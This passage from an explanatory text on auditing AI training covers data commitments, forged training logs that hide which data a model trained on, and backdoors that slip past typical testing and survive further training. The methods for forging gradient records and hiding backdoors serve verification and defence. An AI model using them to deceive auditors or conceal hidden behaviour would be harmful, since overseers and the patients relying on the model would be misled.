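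Even a complete record covers only what entered the training directly. Suppose C trains on 10,000 example conversations written by a competitor's model that had trained on the examination. Some of those conversations may reflect the examination questions. C can commit to the conversations and prove that it trained on nothing else, yet the examination may still have influenced its model. The same can happen if C trains its model to imitate the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word, if the teacher had trained on the examination.

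Other routes leave no text behind. C might use another model to decide which conversations to keep, so that only that model's choices affect the dataset. Or C might pick the learning rate that gave the best examination score in private trials.

C can extend the record by treating data generation as a separate stage, with commitments to the teacher's weights, the prompts, the seeds and the outputs. A verifier could then replay the generation. But the hospital would still need to know how the teacher was trained, and C cannot answer that if the teacher is a commercial model accessed over the internet. C can still prove that no undeclared file entered its training, and list the models that helped produce the declared files.

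### The dispute over forged training data

Different data can sometimes explain the same training step. In the one-weight model used earlier to show how a proof works, the example x = 2, y = 4 gave a gradient of 4 and moved the weight from 3 to 2. Now take x = 1, y = −1:

g = (3 × 1 − (−1)) × 1 = 4

The weight again moves from 3 to 2, so a trainer could name either example and give a valid proof of the step.

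Thudi and colleagues showed that something similar is approximately possible in ordinary neural networks. The update depends on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. They concluded that a training record cannot formally prove that a data point was not used. If a publisher complained that A had trained on its books, A could search for other texts with similar gradients, put those in its log instead, and claim that it had never used the books. This would take much less computation than training again without them.

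Suliman and colleagues questioned how well the published attacks work. They ran them on four networks with up to 5.7 million weights and compared the errors with ordinary hardware noise. When the attacker replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise they had seen for two common number formats, and about 100 times for a third, bfloat16. A verifier with a well-chosen tolerance would therefore detect the replacement.

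The attacks did better when they replaced only one example in a batch of 100. With bfloat16, the error was then sometimes no larger than the noise. This is worrying because someone hiding a single patient's record needs to replace very little, and developers often train language models in bfloat16. However, the error varied a lot during training, and a forger has to replace the record every time it appears.

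Suliman and colleagues studied *exact* forgeries. They proved that in a fully connected network (a basic design) trained on one example at a time, two different examples with ordinary class labels never give the same gradient. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes, but most would not be valid data (valid images, for example, have pixel values between 0 and 255). The researchers conjecture that finding valid substitutes may be computationally infeasible.

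*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that a verifier can check on a particular checkpoint to prove that no other data could have produced it at that step. Every checkpoint sampled in the experiments met them. According to Suliman and colleagues, the paper would allow no replay error at all, since the same seeds, software and hardware should give the same bits. They call this standard unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. Their objection is somewhat weaker since Open-1B, whose training steps give identical bits on several kinds of processor.

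Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain assumptions, the set of data points able to imitate a given gradient becomes vanishingly small as the tolerance shrinks. Forged data should therefore look unusual, and an auditor might detect them by comparing them with normal data. The proof measures volumes in a continuous space, so it does not apply directly to text. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods within a zero-knowledge system.

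The trainers' chain offers a simpler defence because the forger in these attacks looks for substitutes after the run, when it knows which updates to imitate. If A anchored its data commitment before training, it cannot swap in other texts when the publisher complains. It also cannot easily prepare misleading examples beforehand if a later beacon value sets the batch order, because it won't know the weights at the point when each example is used. Choi and colleagues make the same argument for their randomised order. Forgery is therefore a greater danger when a trainer first commits to its logs after the run, and in reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist beforehand.

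### Testing the committed model

A correctly trained model can still give a patient dangerous advice. The hospital still has to test the model, and it should hash the files it tests to check that they match W_C. If it later installs a quantized version, it needs to test that version too.

Suppose the hospital asks 3,000 randomly chosen questions of the kind its staff will ask, and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were one in a thousand, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate for such questions is below one in a thousand.

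Testing a model on typical inputs cannot give the same confidence about rare ones. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank checks a loan model on typical customers, but the firm that trained the model knows how to get an application approved by changing a few of its digits. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger.

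The training record can help the hospital decide what to test. Choi and colleagues point out that auditors can target their tests better if they know what a model trained on, including any data meant to make it safer. For example, if C's conversations contain nothing about drug interactions, the hospital should ask the model many questions about them.

The hospital might also train the model a little further on clean data to try to remove a hidden backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors survive this. They also analyse adding random noise to a classifier's inputs. This can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs, but too much noise makes the model useless.

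C may object that the hospital's questions were unfair, but publishing all of them would let trainers prepare for the next test. Karamuk and colleagues' method lets the hospital commit to the questions before testing and then reveal only those that a later beacon value selects. C can judge the quality of the committed questions from this sample, but cannot tell whether the hospital left out questions that the model would have answered well.
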